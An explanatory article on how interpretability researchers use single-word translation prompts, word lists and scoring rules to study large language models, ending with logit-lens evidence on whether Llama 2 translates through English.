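# Single-word translation as a way to study how large language models translate

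## Why researchers study translation one word at a time

Word-level translation is the task of giving the translation of a single word, with no sentence around it. Researchers use it as a test case when they want to see how a large language model translates. A typical prompt looks like this:

`English: "flower" - 中文: "`

The label 中文 means "Chinese", and the right continuation is 花, the Chinese word for "flower". Here the model translates from English (the source language) into Chinese (the target language).

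Language models can translate "flower" into Chinese, but it is still an open question which parts of the network recognize the word and which parts determine that the answer has to be Chinese. To find out, researchers have to read and overwrite numbers inside the model, so they work with open models, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. Most of the models they use have between 1 and 27 billion parameters, and results from these small models may not hold for the strongest commercial systems.

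### From prompt to next token

The network behind these models is a transformer. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Llama 2, a family of Meta models used throughout this research, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. 花 is a single token in that vocabulary, but the French word "nuage" (cloud) takes more than one, starting with "nu".

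The model starts by looking up a vector, which is just a list of numbers, for each token in the prompt. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, give the dimensions for Llama 2: the version with 7 billion parameters keeps 4,096 numbers per token and has 32 layers, and the version with 70 billion keeps 8,192 and has 80. A layer doesn't replace a vector. It computes an update and adds it on:

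$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $j$, and $f_j$ is everything layer $j$ computes from the vectors at position $i$ and earlier positions. The running total at each position is called the residual stream.

Attention heads and MLP layers compute the updates. An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a head computes a weight for the current position and for each earlier one, forms a weighted mix of the information at those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector there by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies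 by a second matrix, and adds the result back to the residual stream.

In the flower prompt, the last token is an opening quotation mark, and the model predicts the next token from the vector at that position. That vector starts as the table entry for a quotation mark, which contains nothing about flowers or Chinese. Attention heads have to bring in information about both, either directly from the words "flower" and 中文 or through positions in between, and the MLP layers can only rework what has arrived. The last position is also the only one from which heads can reach the whole prompt, since no position has access to anything after it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason it is the natural place to look for a computation that depends on the full input.

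After the final layer, the model multiplies the last position's vector by one more matrix, the unembedding matrix. That yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, and this score is the token's logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

If 花 is the highest-ranked token, the model can output it and the translation is complete. For a longer answer, the model appends each token it produces to the prompt and runs again.

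Because the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is a linear step, Ferrando and colleagues can also write the logit of a token such as 花 as a sum, with one term for each attention head and MLP layer at the last position and one for the original quotation-mark vector (ignoring a rescaling step that most models include). The terms measure how much each component directly contributes to the logit. A head may contribute little directly and still matter a great deal, because later layers build on what it wrote. So researchers also remove a component's output, or replace it with its output from another prompt, and measure how the logit changes.

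### What goes wrong with sentences

People want machines to translate sentences, and hardly anyone needs one to translate a single word like "flower". Researchers still study single words because several things make sentence translation difficult to study directly.

A sentence can have billions of correct translations. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) tried to count them by having annotators build compact networks of equivalent phrasings for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words. In their Spanish example, "el primer ministro italiano" can become "the Italian prime minister" or "the prime minister of Italy", and "premier" or "head of government" can replace "prime minister". The number of possible translations multiplies with each such choice in a sentence. With all annotators' networks combined, the median sentence had over 20 billion English versions. The networks still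 missed some translations. On average, Dreyer and Marcu had to edit 19% of an independent human translation from Arabic, or 34% of one from Chinese, to reach the nearest version in the network.

A sentence can also have many possible translations in Czech. In *Scratching the Surface of Possible Translations*, Bojar, Macháček and colleagues (2013) gave translators up to two hours per sentence. Those using the more productive of two tools wrote down over 255,000 Czech versions of each sentence on average. When two translators worked on the same sentence, their sets shared only 4.4% of the versions.

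Some of this variety is a matter of phrasing. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) lists the choice between active and passive, and the use of optional small words. Some of it also comes from missing information. If the target language marks gender or tense where the source language doesn't, several translations are equally defensible.

A sentence can have billions of good translations, which makes changes in a model's output hard to interpret for researchers studying its internals. Suppose a researcher disables an attention head and the probability of the reference translation falls. The head may have been doing something essential, or the model may have shifted to another good translation with its ability to translate unchanged. Checking how close the new output is to the reference doesn't settle which happened because, as *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation*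 (2022) points out, many good translations differ from one another much more than they differ from a bad one.

Words are also harder to match across languages when they are in a sentence. Their order can change. In an example from *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026), *the red house* becomes *la maison rouge* in French, with "house" before "red". Words in a sentence also constrain each other. In an example from Bojar and colleagues, "a new regulation" can be *nový předpis*, *nová směrnice* or *nové nařízení* in Czech. The three nouns differ in gender and the word for "new" has to agree, so its form depends on which noun is chosen.

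Researchers can still learn something from whole sentences. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes attention heads that follow translated text. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token, attend to the token that came after it, and make that token more likely to come next. In a model with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers, a head in layer 7 did this with random tokens and did something similar across languages. When a text gave the same sentence in English, French and German, the head attended to the earlier word whose meaning was due next. Its attention moved irregularly through the earlier sentences because the languages differ in word order and in how many tokens a word takes. Attending to the right word didn't always directly raise the logit of its translation, and Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers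 had to process the head's output further. The observation therefore shows that a head can track the matching position in a translated text, but not what the rest of the model does with that information.

The last difficulty is deciding at which token of the answer to test whether a component matters, since a sentence takes many tokens and the model predicts each one separately. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) call this the token position problem in *Translation Heads*. When a model translates "I saw the green car" into French as "J'ai vu la voiture verte", it has to choose French at the first token. By the time it reaches "voiture", the preceding words already show that the answer is in French, so a head that carries the choice of language might show no effect there, while a head that carries the meaning "car" might show no effect at any other token.

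Lasnier and colleagues deal with this by letting the model itself pick out the position. They take two prompts, one intact and one corrupted so that some aspect of the task is lost, and feed the model the correct translation token by token under both. At every step they compare the two probability distributions over the next token, and they measure at the step where the distributions are furthest apart:

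$$i^* = \arg\max_i \; D_{KL}\left(P(\cdot \mid c, y_{<i}) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid \tilde{c}, y_{<i})\right)$$

In this formula, $c$ is the intact prompt, $\tilde{c}$ is the corrupted one, $y_{<i}$ is the part of the correct translation before position $i$, and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Choosing the position with the greatest difference is a reasonable rule of thumb, since the missing information is likely to matter most there, but it leaves the other positions unexamined.

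Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, score a whole reference translation instead of choosing one answer token. They add up the log-probabilities of all its tokens and measure how much that total falls when the prompt contains the wrong source sentence. But the score depends on one of billions of possible translations, and a single total can't show which words a component helped with.

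### What a single word lets researchers control

In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the components that translation depends on. They studied single words because existing collections of translated sentences were awkward to use, due to "the lack of one-to-one word alignment between source and target ...". They also write that the simplified task gave them "crucial experimental control to isolate core mechanisms".

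When the answer is a single token, the token position problem doesn't arise. Everything the model has worked out about the flower and about Chinese must be present at the quotation mark, because the next token, 花, is the whole answer. Some words are split into several tokens. With "nuage", the measurement covers only "nu", which is why Lasnier and colleagues describe the next token in such tests as the entire answer "or at least a good part of it". Some researchers accept longer answers and measure at every token, as in the word-translation test of *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025), but they then have to measure at several positions again.

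The correct token is also known in advance, so a researcher can use the probability of 花 as the score without judging the quality of a translation. Wendler and colleagues designed their prompts so that the next token would be obvious and would belong to only one language, which rules out tokens like "an", a word in English, French and German. To make the token obvious, they put four solved examples before the question, a technique called few-shot prompting. Some words still have several correct translations. A shop in French can be a "magasin", a "boutique" or a "commerce". *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) handles this by adding up the probabilities of the first tokens of all the accepted words, which is manageable for a handful of synonyms but not for 20 billion sentences.

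Researchers can also change the languages while keeping the meaning fixed, an advantage that Dumas and colleagues explain most clearly. They treat a prompt as a form with blanks for the source language, target language and concept, each of which can be filled in independently. The table shows this for the flower prompt, along with a matched prompt of the kind that Zhang and colleagues use.

| Prompt | What differs from the opening prompt | Right answer |
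|---|---|---|
| `English: "flower" - 中文: "` | nothing | 花 |
| `Français: "fleur" - 中文: "` | source language | 花 |
| `English: "flower" - Deutsch: "` | target language | Blume |
| `English: "snow" - 中文: "` | concept | 雪 |
| `English: "flower" - Nothing: "` | no target language | none |

An internal state that is the same for "flower" and "fleur" but different for "snow" may carry the word's meaning. One that changes only when the target language switches from Chinese to German probably has to do with the target language. A single noun has no word order, so researchers can change the target language without changing word order too. This is harder with sentences. *Separating Syntax from Language* notes that the target language fully determines the word order in its test sentences, so switching from French to Dutch also moves the adjective. The experimenters needed a special design to tell the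 two effects apart.

The last row of the table shows the remaining control, a matched prompt in which Zhang and colleagues replace the name of the target language with the word "Nothing" and leave the quotation marks, the dash and the source word unchanged. The model still processes an English noun in the same layout, but it has no language to translate into. A component that behaves the same way in both prompts is presumably responding to the noun or the layout. If replacing a component's output with its output from the "Nothing" prompt lowers the logit of 花, the component was carrying something the translation needed.

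What a component appears to carry depends on how the prompt was corrupted. The "Nothing" prompt changes one word, but that word both named the target language and marked the line as a translation, so a component that reacts to the change could be carrying either kind of information. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues, 2026) instead uses few-shot prompts and shuffles the answers among the solved examples, so that "snow" might appear with 山 (mountain) and "mountain" with 雪 (snow). The answers are all still in Chinese but no longer match the words they translate, so a component that only signals "Chinese" should have little to repair. Two studies can therefore both report "the heads that matter for translation" and be describing different things, so it's worth checking which corrupted prompt each one used.

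### The assumption underneath

Studying translation one word at a time assumes that whatever the model does to translate "flower" as 花 in a bare prompt, it also does when "flower" appears in the middle of a paragraph. If it doesn't, the experiments describe a process that the model doesn't use in ordinary translation.

There are decent reasons to expect some overlap between how a model translates single words and how it translates sentences. The model uses the same weights for both, and it also produces a translated sentence one token at a time, through the same layers. In both cases, the content of each source word has to reach the position where the model produces its translation. The attention head that Olsson and colleagues found tracked this kind of correspondence in whole sentences.

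But the assumption could be wrong. A line like the flower prompt resembles an entry in a vocabulary list, and Zhang and colleagues remark that such a line "might naturally appear in the pretraining corpus", the text on which the model was first trained. The model can therefore handle the format without special instruction, but it could also answer from something like a memorised glossary, which it might seldom do in running text. Translating a sentence also requires work that translating a single word doesn't, such as picking the sense that fits the context or making "new" agree with a noun.

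Laiyk and colleagues write that the word level "provides a controlled setting" but misses much of what translation involves. They leave open whether their result extends to sentences, idioms or grammatical agreement. Zhang and colleagues name sentence-level work as the next step for their analysis.

Researchers need to test whether the components that matter for single words also matter for sentences. One way is to disable or retrain the components identified with single-word prompts and see how well the model then translates full sentences. Another is to search for components using sentences from the start, as Lasnier and colleagues do, and compare the two sets. If a head matters for translating 花 but switching it off doesn't harm sentence translation, the single-word finding about that head applies only to isolated words.

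## How the prompts, word lists and language pairs are chosen

Most word-level translation tests follow the one that Wendler and colleagues built to find out whether Llama 2 passes through English when translating, for example, from French to Chinese. So each answer had to be obvious and belong to only one language, and nearly all of their other choices follow from these two requirements. Later researchers asked different questions but kept much of the design.

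### Starting from the model's vocabulary

Wendler and colleagues searched Llama 2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words with an English translation that is also a single token. They found 139, "mostly nouns". Because 花 and "flower" are each one token, a researcher can read a single probability for each word. Chinese also makes this simpler because it is written without spaces between words. In French or German, Llama 2 may have separate tokens for the same word with and without a space in front, and the researcher has to count both.

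They then translated the words into German, French and Russian with the translation service DeepL. A word on its own can be ambiguous, so they also had DeepL translate a sentence containing it and removed cases where the two translations didn't match. They dropped any word whose translation begins with the same token as the English word. "Photograph" and the French "photographier" both begin with "photo", so a high probability for "photo" wouldn't show whether the answer would be English or French.

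This left 104 German, 115 Russian and 56 French words. French probably lost so many because much of its vocabulary looks like English. Wendler and colleagues could make 118 prompts from French into Chinese but only 57 from Chinese into French. The remaining French answers are therefore an unrepresentative sample of French, missing many of the words a model could most easily guess from English.

A prompt in their format has four solved lines and then the question:

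```
Deutsch: "Schnee" - 中文: "雪"
Deutsch: "Berg" - 中文: "山"
Deutsch: "Buch" - 中文: "书"
Deutsch: "Feuer" - 中文: "火"
Deutsch: "Blume" - 中文: "
```

Each word had its own prompt, with four examples drawn at random from the rest of the list. The examples show that the answer should be a single word in quotation marks, but they also reveal the target language. Even without the label 中文, the model could infer from the earlier answers that the next one should be Chinese. A bare prompt, which has no examples, indicates the target language only through the label.

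### Repetition and fill-in-the-blank tasks

Wendler and colleagues gave the model two more tasks with the same words. In the repetition task, both languages are the same, so the last line becomes `中文: "花" - 中文: "` and the model only has to copy the word. In the fill-in-the-blank (cloze) task, the model has to supply "flower" from a description of something that "is often given as a gift and can be found in gardens", and the question doesn't contain the word in any language. GPT-4 wrote the English sentences, and each prompt included two solved examples.

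The repetition and fill-in-the-blank tasks help narrow down the cause of a pattern in the model's middle layers. If the pattern appears in both of these tasks as well as in translation, it can't be specific to translation. If it appears in translation and fill-in-the-blank but not in repetition, it probably has to do with meaning, since a model can copy a word without understanding it. However, Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model may need some grasp of meaning just to recognise that the task is to copy.

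A control task is also of little use if the model can't do it. When Wendler and colleagues added a list of 99 Estonian words, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a 0% success rate on the fill-in-the-blank questions. They thought that accepting synonyms, or having human experts write the sentences, might have raised the success rate.

### Two more lists of simple words

Zhang and colleagues selected words from Llama 2's vocabulary in the same way, and report 139 Chinese, 120 German, 115 Russian and 118 French words. These counts exactly match the sizes of Wendler and colleagues' Chinese list and their sets of prompts from German, Russian and French into Chinese, so the two groups probably used much the same words. If their results agree, that is weaker evidence than if they had chosen their words independently.

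Their prompts, however, leave out the solved examples and vary the wording. Some look like the flower line, some are instructions to translate a word, and others are questions about how to say it in another language. Varying the wording gives some protection against findings that depend on one layout. They also wrote corrupted versions of each wording, and they kept only the words that the model already translated correctly.

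Dumas and colleagues started with an existing list, the 200 "picturable" words of Basic English, a simplified version of English. These words name things one can draw, such as "ant", "apple" and "book". They looked up each word in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary organised by meaning, and collected all the words it listed for the concept in each language. The German list for "cat", for example, includes both "Katze" and "Kater".

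The answers on this list no longer have to be single tokens. Dumas and colleagues require only that the sets of first tokens they compare don't overlap. In an experiment with two concepts and two target languages, no token may count towards more than one of the possible answers. This rule limits which words can be paired, as does the requirement that the two concepts differ. The 200 pairs of prompts in the main experiment contain only 41 different concepts on one side and 38 on the other. The published confidence intervals treat the 200 pairs as the sample, so they may understate how much the results would change with other words.

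In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) reused this list in 13 languages: Chinese, Dutch, English, Estonian, Finnish, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish. They replaced the dash in the prompt with an arrow and again gave five solved examples.

### ChiKhaPo

People write in more than 3,800 languages, and the lists above cover 13 of them. *ChiKhaPo* (Chang and Bafna, 2025) presents a much broader benchmark built from existing dictionaries. Its word-translation test covers 2,746 languages, each paired with English. The benchmark includes 498 languages from Papua New Guinea. It takes each word's translations from GATITOS and the Intercontinental Dictionary Series. Where those have none, it uses PanLex, which is far larger but contains many errors.

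The benchmark has three other tasks, which come progressively closer to ordinary translation. In the first, the model translates a word that appears in a sentence. Chang and Bafna could set this up for 525 languages. The other two tasks need translated sentences and cover 211 languages. The second measures the probability the model assigns to the correct next word in a partly finished translation. In the third, the model translates the whole sentence, and the score depends on how many of the right words appear, in any order.

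The prompts for single words are instructions with no solved examples, such as a request to translate the word and answer with one word only. Chang and Bafna chose different prompts for different models by trying out candidates in Spanish.

An answer counts as correct if it matches a dictionary entry, contains one, or resembles one closely enough to be an inflected form. For example, "el encanto" is correct where the dictionary has "encanto" (charm). Answers in English can also match synonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. A manual check of 283 of these decisions found 2.5% false positives and 2.5% false negatives. When a sentence was given as context, false positives rose to 10.7%. The dictionaries don't separate the senses of a word, so a translation can be marked correct even if it doesn't fit the sentence.

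Chang and Bafna tested six open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B did best on isolated words, averaging 14.0% into English and 3.6% out of English across all languages. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which accepts WordNet synonyms only for English answers. Chang and Bafna interpret the gap as a real difference between understanding a word and producing it, which fits earlier research on translation.

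Single-word scores also correlated with the quality of sentence translation. Chang and Bafna compared them with BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation, in the languages for which they had translated sentences. The correlation was 0.873 into English and 0.769 out of English. A word list can therefore be an easy way to estimate how well a model handles a language. The correlation is only weak evidence that the model translates words and sentences by the same internal process, because a model is likely to do well on both in a language with plenty of training text.

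### Verbs, adverbs and shared words

Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, drew on ChiKhaPo for a list closer to ordinary vocabulary. They picked 125 concepts at random across frequency levels within the 20,000 most common English words: 40 nouns, 40 verbs, 25 adjectives and 20 adverbs. Many of the words belong to more than one class. "Dance", for example, counts as a noun, but the German answer may be "Tanz" or "tanzen". The list is balanced only in English, since a translation may be rarer than the original or belong to another class.

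The nine languages are Chinese, English, French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. Each can be translated into the eight others, which makes 72 directions. Körner and colleagues set aside 25 concepts for the solved examples and used the other 100 as questions, for a total of 7,200 word pairs.

Körner and colleagues kept inflected forms and words that look alike in both languages, unlike Wendler and colleagues. For example, "ala" means "wing" in both Spanish and Italian, so copying it is the right answer. The two words are identical in 4.4% of the pairs, share some tokens in another 18.5%, and share none in the remaining 77.1%. Wendler and colleagues' filter removed answers that begin like the English word, so it would have hidden much of what a model can achieve by copying from English. Körner and colleagues never used identical words in the solved examples, because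 they wanted to prompt the model to translate. They acknowledge that this may make the model less likely to copy even where copying is correct.

The researchers collected candidates for the lists of accepted answers from five machine translation systems, DeepL and several dictionaries, but kept a word only if at least one of the translation systems had produced it. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to remove candidates with the wrong meaning, number or word class, and checked the rest by hand. For the German "schnell", for instance, the Italian "veloce" (fast) and "velocemente" (quickly) are both acceptable, but "velocità" (speed) isn't.

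The list was tested on EuroLLM 1.7B, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters, to check that it wasn't too hard for a small model. EuroLLM got 61.1% right.

| Word list | Languages | Words | Prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wendler and colleagues | Chinese, English, French, German, Russian | 139 Chinese, 115 Russian, 104 German, 56 French | four solved examples | probability of the answer's possible first tokens |
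| Zhang and colleagues | the same five | 139 Chinese, 120 German, 118 French, 115 Russian | no examples, several wordings | change in the correct token's logit |
| Dumas and colleagues | 13 | 200 picturable words | five solved examples | first-token probabilities, summed over synonyms |
| Körner and colleagues | 9, in 72 directions | 100 questions and 25 examples | five solved examples | exact match with any accepted answer |
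| Chang and Bafna | 2,746, to and from English | about 4,800 per language on average | instruction without examples | lenient match with dictionary entries |

### Scoring an answer by hand

To compare the scoring rules using invented probabilities, suppose a model assigns 花 a probability of 0.70 after the flower prompt. The simplest score is 0.70. Wendler and colleagues also count other tokens that could begin the same answer. Llama 2 can produce a Chinese character as a series of byte tokens, so if the token for the first byte of 花 has a probability of 0.01, the score becomes 0.71. For the English word, they add up the probabilities of tokens such as "f", "fl" and "flow", with and without a space in front. This can count slightly too much, because "f" could also be the start of "fish".

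Now suppose that the word is "shop" and the target language is French. The model gives 0.40 to the first token of "magasin", 0.25 to that of "boutique" and 0.10 to that of "commerce". Under the rule that Dumas and colleagues use, the score is the sum:

$$0.40 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.75$$

If the list contained only "magasin", the same output would score 0.40. If two synonyms begin with the same token, as "Katze" and "Kater" may both begin with "Kat", that token counts once. Trinley and colleagues also sum over synonyms, and they apply a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches.

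Both rules look only at how a word begins. To score all of a longer word, Körner and colleagues feed the model the correct tokens one at a time, take the logarithm of each token's probability, and divide the total by the number of tokens $n$:

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid \text{prompt}, w_{<i})$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th token of the word and $w_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. Say the model has to translate "cloud" into French, and the tokenizer splits "nuage" into "nu" and "age". The model gives "nu" a probability of 0.50 and, once "nu" is in place, gives "age" 0.90. The score is

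$$\frac{\ln 0.50 + \ln 0.90}{2} = \frac{-0.693 - 0.105}{2} \approx -0.40$$

Suppose the model also gives 0.48 to the single token "cloud", a mistaken copy of the question. Its score is $\ln 0.48 \approx -0.73$, so "nuage" still scores higher. Without the division, "nuage" would have a total of −0.80 and "cloud" would score higher. The division is meant to stop long words from losing merely for their length, but it can also favour them, because the end of a word is often easy to predict from its beginning and these easy tokens raise the average. Körner and colleagues list this dependence on length and tokenization among the limitations of their method.

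They use this token-by-token score to follow competing answers through the layers. To measure accuracy, they let the model write up to 16 tokens, cut the text at the closing quotation mark, and check whether the result is on the list, ignoring capitalization. This makes the marking depend much less on tokenization. But an exact match is a coarse measure for studying the model's internals. If disabling an attention head lowers the probability of 花 from 0.95 to 0.55, the model still writes 花 and the accuracy doesn't change.

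Zhang and colleagues get a finer measure by calculating how much an intervention changes the correct token's logit, as a fraction of its original value. A fall from 20 to 18 is a change of 10%. These percentages are hard to interpret because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. If every logit were 10 points higher, the model would behave identically, but the same fall would be from 30 to 28, or 6.7%. The measure can rank components within one model on one set of prompts, but comparisons between models are less reliable.

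### How the choices affect the results

Researchers favour Chinese as the target language because its answers are easy to score. In Wendler and colleagues' repetition and fill-in-the-blank tasks, every Chinese answer is a single token, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian answers. A score for Chinese therefore covers the whole word, while a score for Russian usually covers only the beginning of the word. This makes Chinese hard to compare with the other languages, because a difference in results could come from the language itself or from how the words are split into tokens.

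In the repetition task, the Chinese word became probable in the middle layers at least as early as its English equivalent, while for French, German and Russian the English word came first. Wendler and colleagues thought tokenization might explain this difference. It can't be the whole explanation, because Estonian behaved much like Chinese in that task even though only one of its 99 words is a single token.

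Zhang and colleagues found fewer prominent attention heads when they translated into or out of English, and they also attributed their result to tokenization, saying that some English words take several tokens. This is puzzling because they had chosen words with single-token English translations.

Limiting the list to common nouns makes the task easier. A word like "ant" has one main sense and usually one obvious translation. With a verb, the model would have to choose a form, and a word like "dance" could be either a noun or a verb. Common nouns are also the words a model is most likely to have memorised from vocabulary lists. Dumas and colleagues say that more complex concepts might behave differently, and that they didn't test words tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

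Zhang and colleagues keep only words that the model already translates correctly. This is reasonable because a researcher can't trace how a model produces 花 if it never produces it. But the results then describe successful translation and can't explain failures. In a language that the model knows poorly, the remaining words are probably the easiest ones, so two languages may look more alike inside the model than they would with a full list. Selection also means that accuracy starts at 100% in tests where researchers switch components off. It can only fall from there, and almost any disturbance may make the model fail on words it barely got right.

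Incomplete lists of synonyms lower scores unevenly. Körner and colleagues expect most errors in their list to be missing valid translations, and warn that this favours languages with better coverage. Missing synonyms can also distort experiments on the network itself. If "magasin" is on the list and "boutique" isn't, an intervention that shifts probability from "boutique" to "magasin" will appear to improve the translation.

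The word lists used to study models' internals leave out most of the world's languages. Those of Wendler, Zhang, Dumas, Körner and their colleagues cover 15 languages in total, which don't include Arabic, any Turkic language or any language native to Africa. Some of the languages they do include may be ones the model wasn't built for. Trinley and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 8B officially supports only 6 of the 13 languages they test, and that Chinese-LLaMA-2, a version of Llama 2 adapted to Chinese, officially supports only Chinese. So if Finnish words hardly appear in a model's middle layers, the reason may be that the model knows little Finnish.

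These gaps would be hard to fill with the same models. In Chang and Bafna's test, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 19.1% when translating from English into Indo-European languages, the family that includes most European languages and Hindi. It averaged 1.4% when translating into Atlantic-Congo languages, a large African family that includes Swahili and Yoruba. An experiment that needs correct answers would have almost no words left to use in those languages.

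## Reading the middle layers: does the model pass through English?

When Llama 2 translates the French "fleur" into the Chinese 花, halfway through the network it looks as if it were about to produce the English word "flower". Researchers disagree about whether this means that the model translates through English. Part of the disagreement is about the logit lens, the method they use to read the middle layers.

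### The logit lens

A model normally applies its unembedding matrix only to the vector that leaves the final layer. Vectors in earlier layers have the same length, so a researcher can apply the matrix to them too and see which token the model would produce if it stopped there. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method in 2020. For the vector $h^{(j)}$ at the last position after layer $j$, the lens gives

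$$P_j(t) = \text{softmax}\left(U \cdot \text{norm}(h^{(j)})\right)_t$$

where $U$ is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling step that the model applies before its output.

This invented example leaves out the rescaling. Suppose a model has only three words and keeps only three numbers per token. The first number stands for the meaning "flower". The second goes up when the answer should be in Chinese. The third holds information that other layers need but that doesn't affect the choice of word. In the unembedding matrix, "flower" has the row (4, 0, 0), 花 has (3, 2, 0) and "snow" has (−4, 0, 0). To get a word's logit, the model multiplies each number in the word's row by the matching number in the token's vector and adds up the results. The vector (1, 0, 5) therefore gives logits of 4, 3 and −4, which softmax turns into the probabilities in the middle row of the table.

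| Layer | Vector | "flower" | 花 | "snow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| early | (0, 0, 5) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| middle | (1, 0, 5) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| final | (1, 2, 0) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The lens gives "flower" in the middle layer, although none of the three numbers stands for English. The English word scores higher only because its row has a larger first entry than the row for 花. The third number doesn't affect the lens's output, even though it's the largest.

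### The detour in Llama 2

Wendler and colleagues applied the lens to Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. English makes up 89.7% of the models' training text and Chinese only 0.13%, which is still 2.6 billion tokens. In the main experiment, the models translated words from German, French and Russian into Chinese in 353 prompts. At each layer, the researchers recorded the probability of the correct Chinese word and of its English equivalent.

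Neither the English word nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined, while the Chinese word's slowly increased. The Chinese word's probability then overtook the English word's and rose steeply in the last five layers. All three models followed this pattern. The source word had a probability of zero throughout, so the lens wasn't just displaying a word from the prompt.

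The fill-in-the-blank task produced the same pattern, so the detour through English isn't specific to translation. The pattern was weaker in the repetition task, where Chinese was an exception. Mistral 7B, which is not a Llama model, behaved the same way. When the smallest Llama 2 translated into Estonian, a language it handles badly, English words again came first.

The lens registers only the part of a vector that affects the choice of the next token. To estimate how large that part is, Wendler and colleagues defined a quantity called token energy:

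$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\,\|\hat{U}h\|^2 / \|h\|^2}{\frac{1}{v^2}\,\|\hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top}\|_F^2}$$

Here $v$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $\hat{U}$ is the unembedding matrix with every row scaled to length 1. The numerator is the average squared cosine between the vector and the token rows, which measures how closely their directions match. The denominator is the same average over pairs of token rows. A token energy of 100% means the vector is as close to the tokens' directions as a typical token is.

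They combined this with the entropy of the lens's probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The maximum for Llama 2's vocabulary is about 15 bits. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the measurements fell into three phases:

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
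| 71–80 | low | rises to about 30% | Chinese |

During the English phase, the lens assigns a high probability to its top token, but much of the vector points in directions that hardly affect the next token. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model first combines the input tokens into larger units, then represents the answer as a concept, and finally turns the concept into a word in the target language. In their account, the concept lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one because the model was trained on so much English. They present this as an explanation that fits the measurements, and say they know little about how the concepts are arranged.

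### Two explanations for the same pattern

The simplest explanation is that the model works in English. On this account, it turns "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into 花. Wendler and colleagues quote a news report's claim that the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, defend a more careful version, in which models determine meaning in a space that is shaped by English and closer to it than to other languages.

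Wendler and colleagues prefer the explanation that the model works with meanings shared across languages, and that these meanings lie closer to English words. Dumas and colleagues also argue for shared meanings. The lens alone can't settle the question, because it gave "flower" for a vector that contained only a meaning in the invented example, and it would also give "flower" for a vector that stood for the English word.

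The two explanations make different predictions about ambiguous words. If a model replaced the French "printemps" with the English word "spring", it would lose the difference between the season and the metal coil, and it might translate "printemps" into German as "Feder" (coil). A model working with meanings would keep the two senses apart. This test isn't conclusive, though, because later layers can still fetch information about the French word from earlier positions in the prompt.

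Researchers can also intervene in the network. If meanings are shared across languages, an internal state taken from a French or Chinese prompt should work about as well as one taken from an English prompt. Schut and colleagues tried a version of this, and Dumas and colleagues tested the idea by swapping states between prompts.

Testing models trained on less English is easier and can show where the bias comes from. But it can't show whether the middle layers hold words or meanings, because under both explanations, less English in training should mean less English in those layers.

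### Models trained on other languages

*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three models with 13 billion parameters each. Only 0.1% of Llama 2's training text was Japanese. Swallow is Llama 2 with further training on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on text with equal amounts of English and Japanese. The dataset had 166 words in English, French, Japanese and Chinese, and Zhong and colleagues picked Japanese-Chinese pairs with different written forms, such as 原則 and 原则 (principle).

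When the models translated from French into Japanese, Llama 2 went through English, Swallow showed a mixture of English and Japanese, and LLM-jp used mostly Japanese. Zhong and colleagues then tested French and Chinese, which made up little of either Japanese model's training data. In LLM-jp, Japanese words were more probable than English ones when the target was Chinese, and English words were more probable when it was French. So the intermediate language isn't always English, and it can depend on the target language. In Swallow, however, Japanese words were more probable when the target was French than when it was Chinese, which the researchers couldn't confidently explain.

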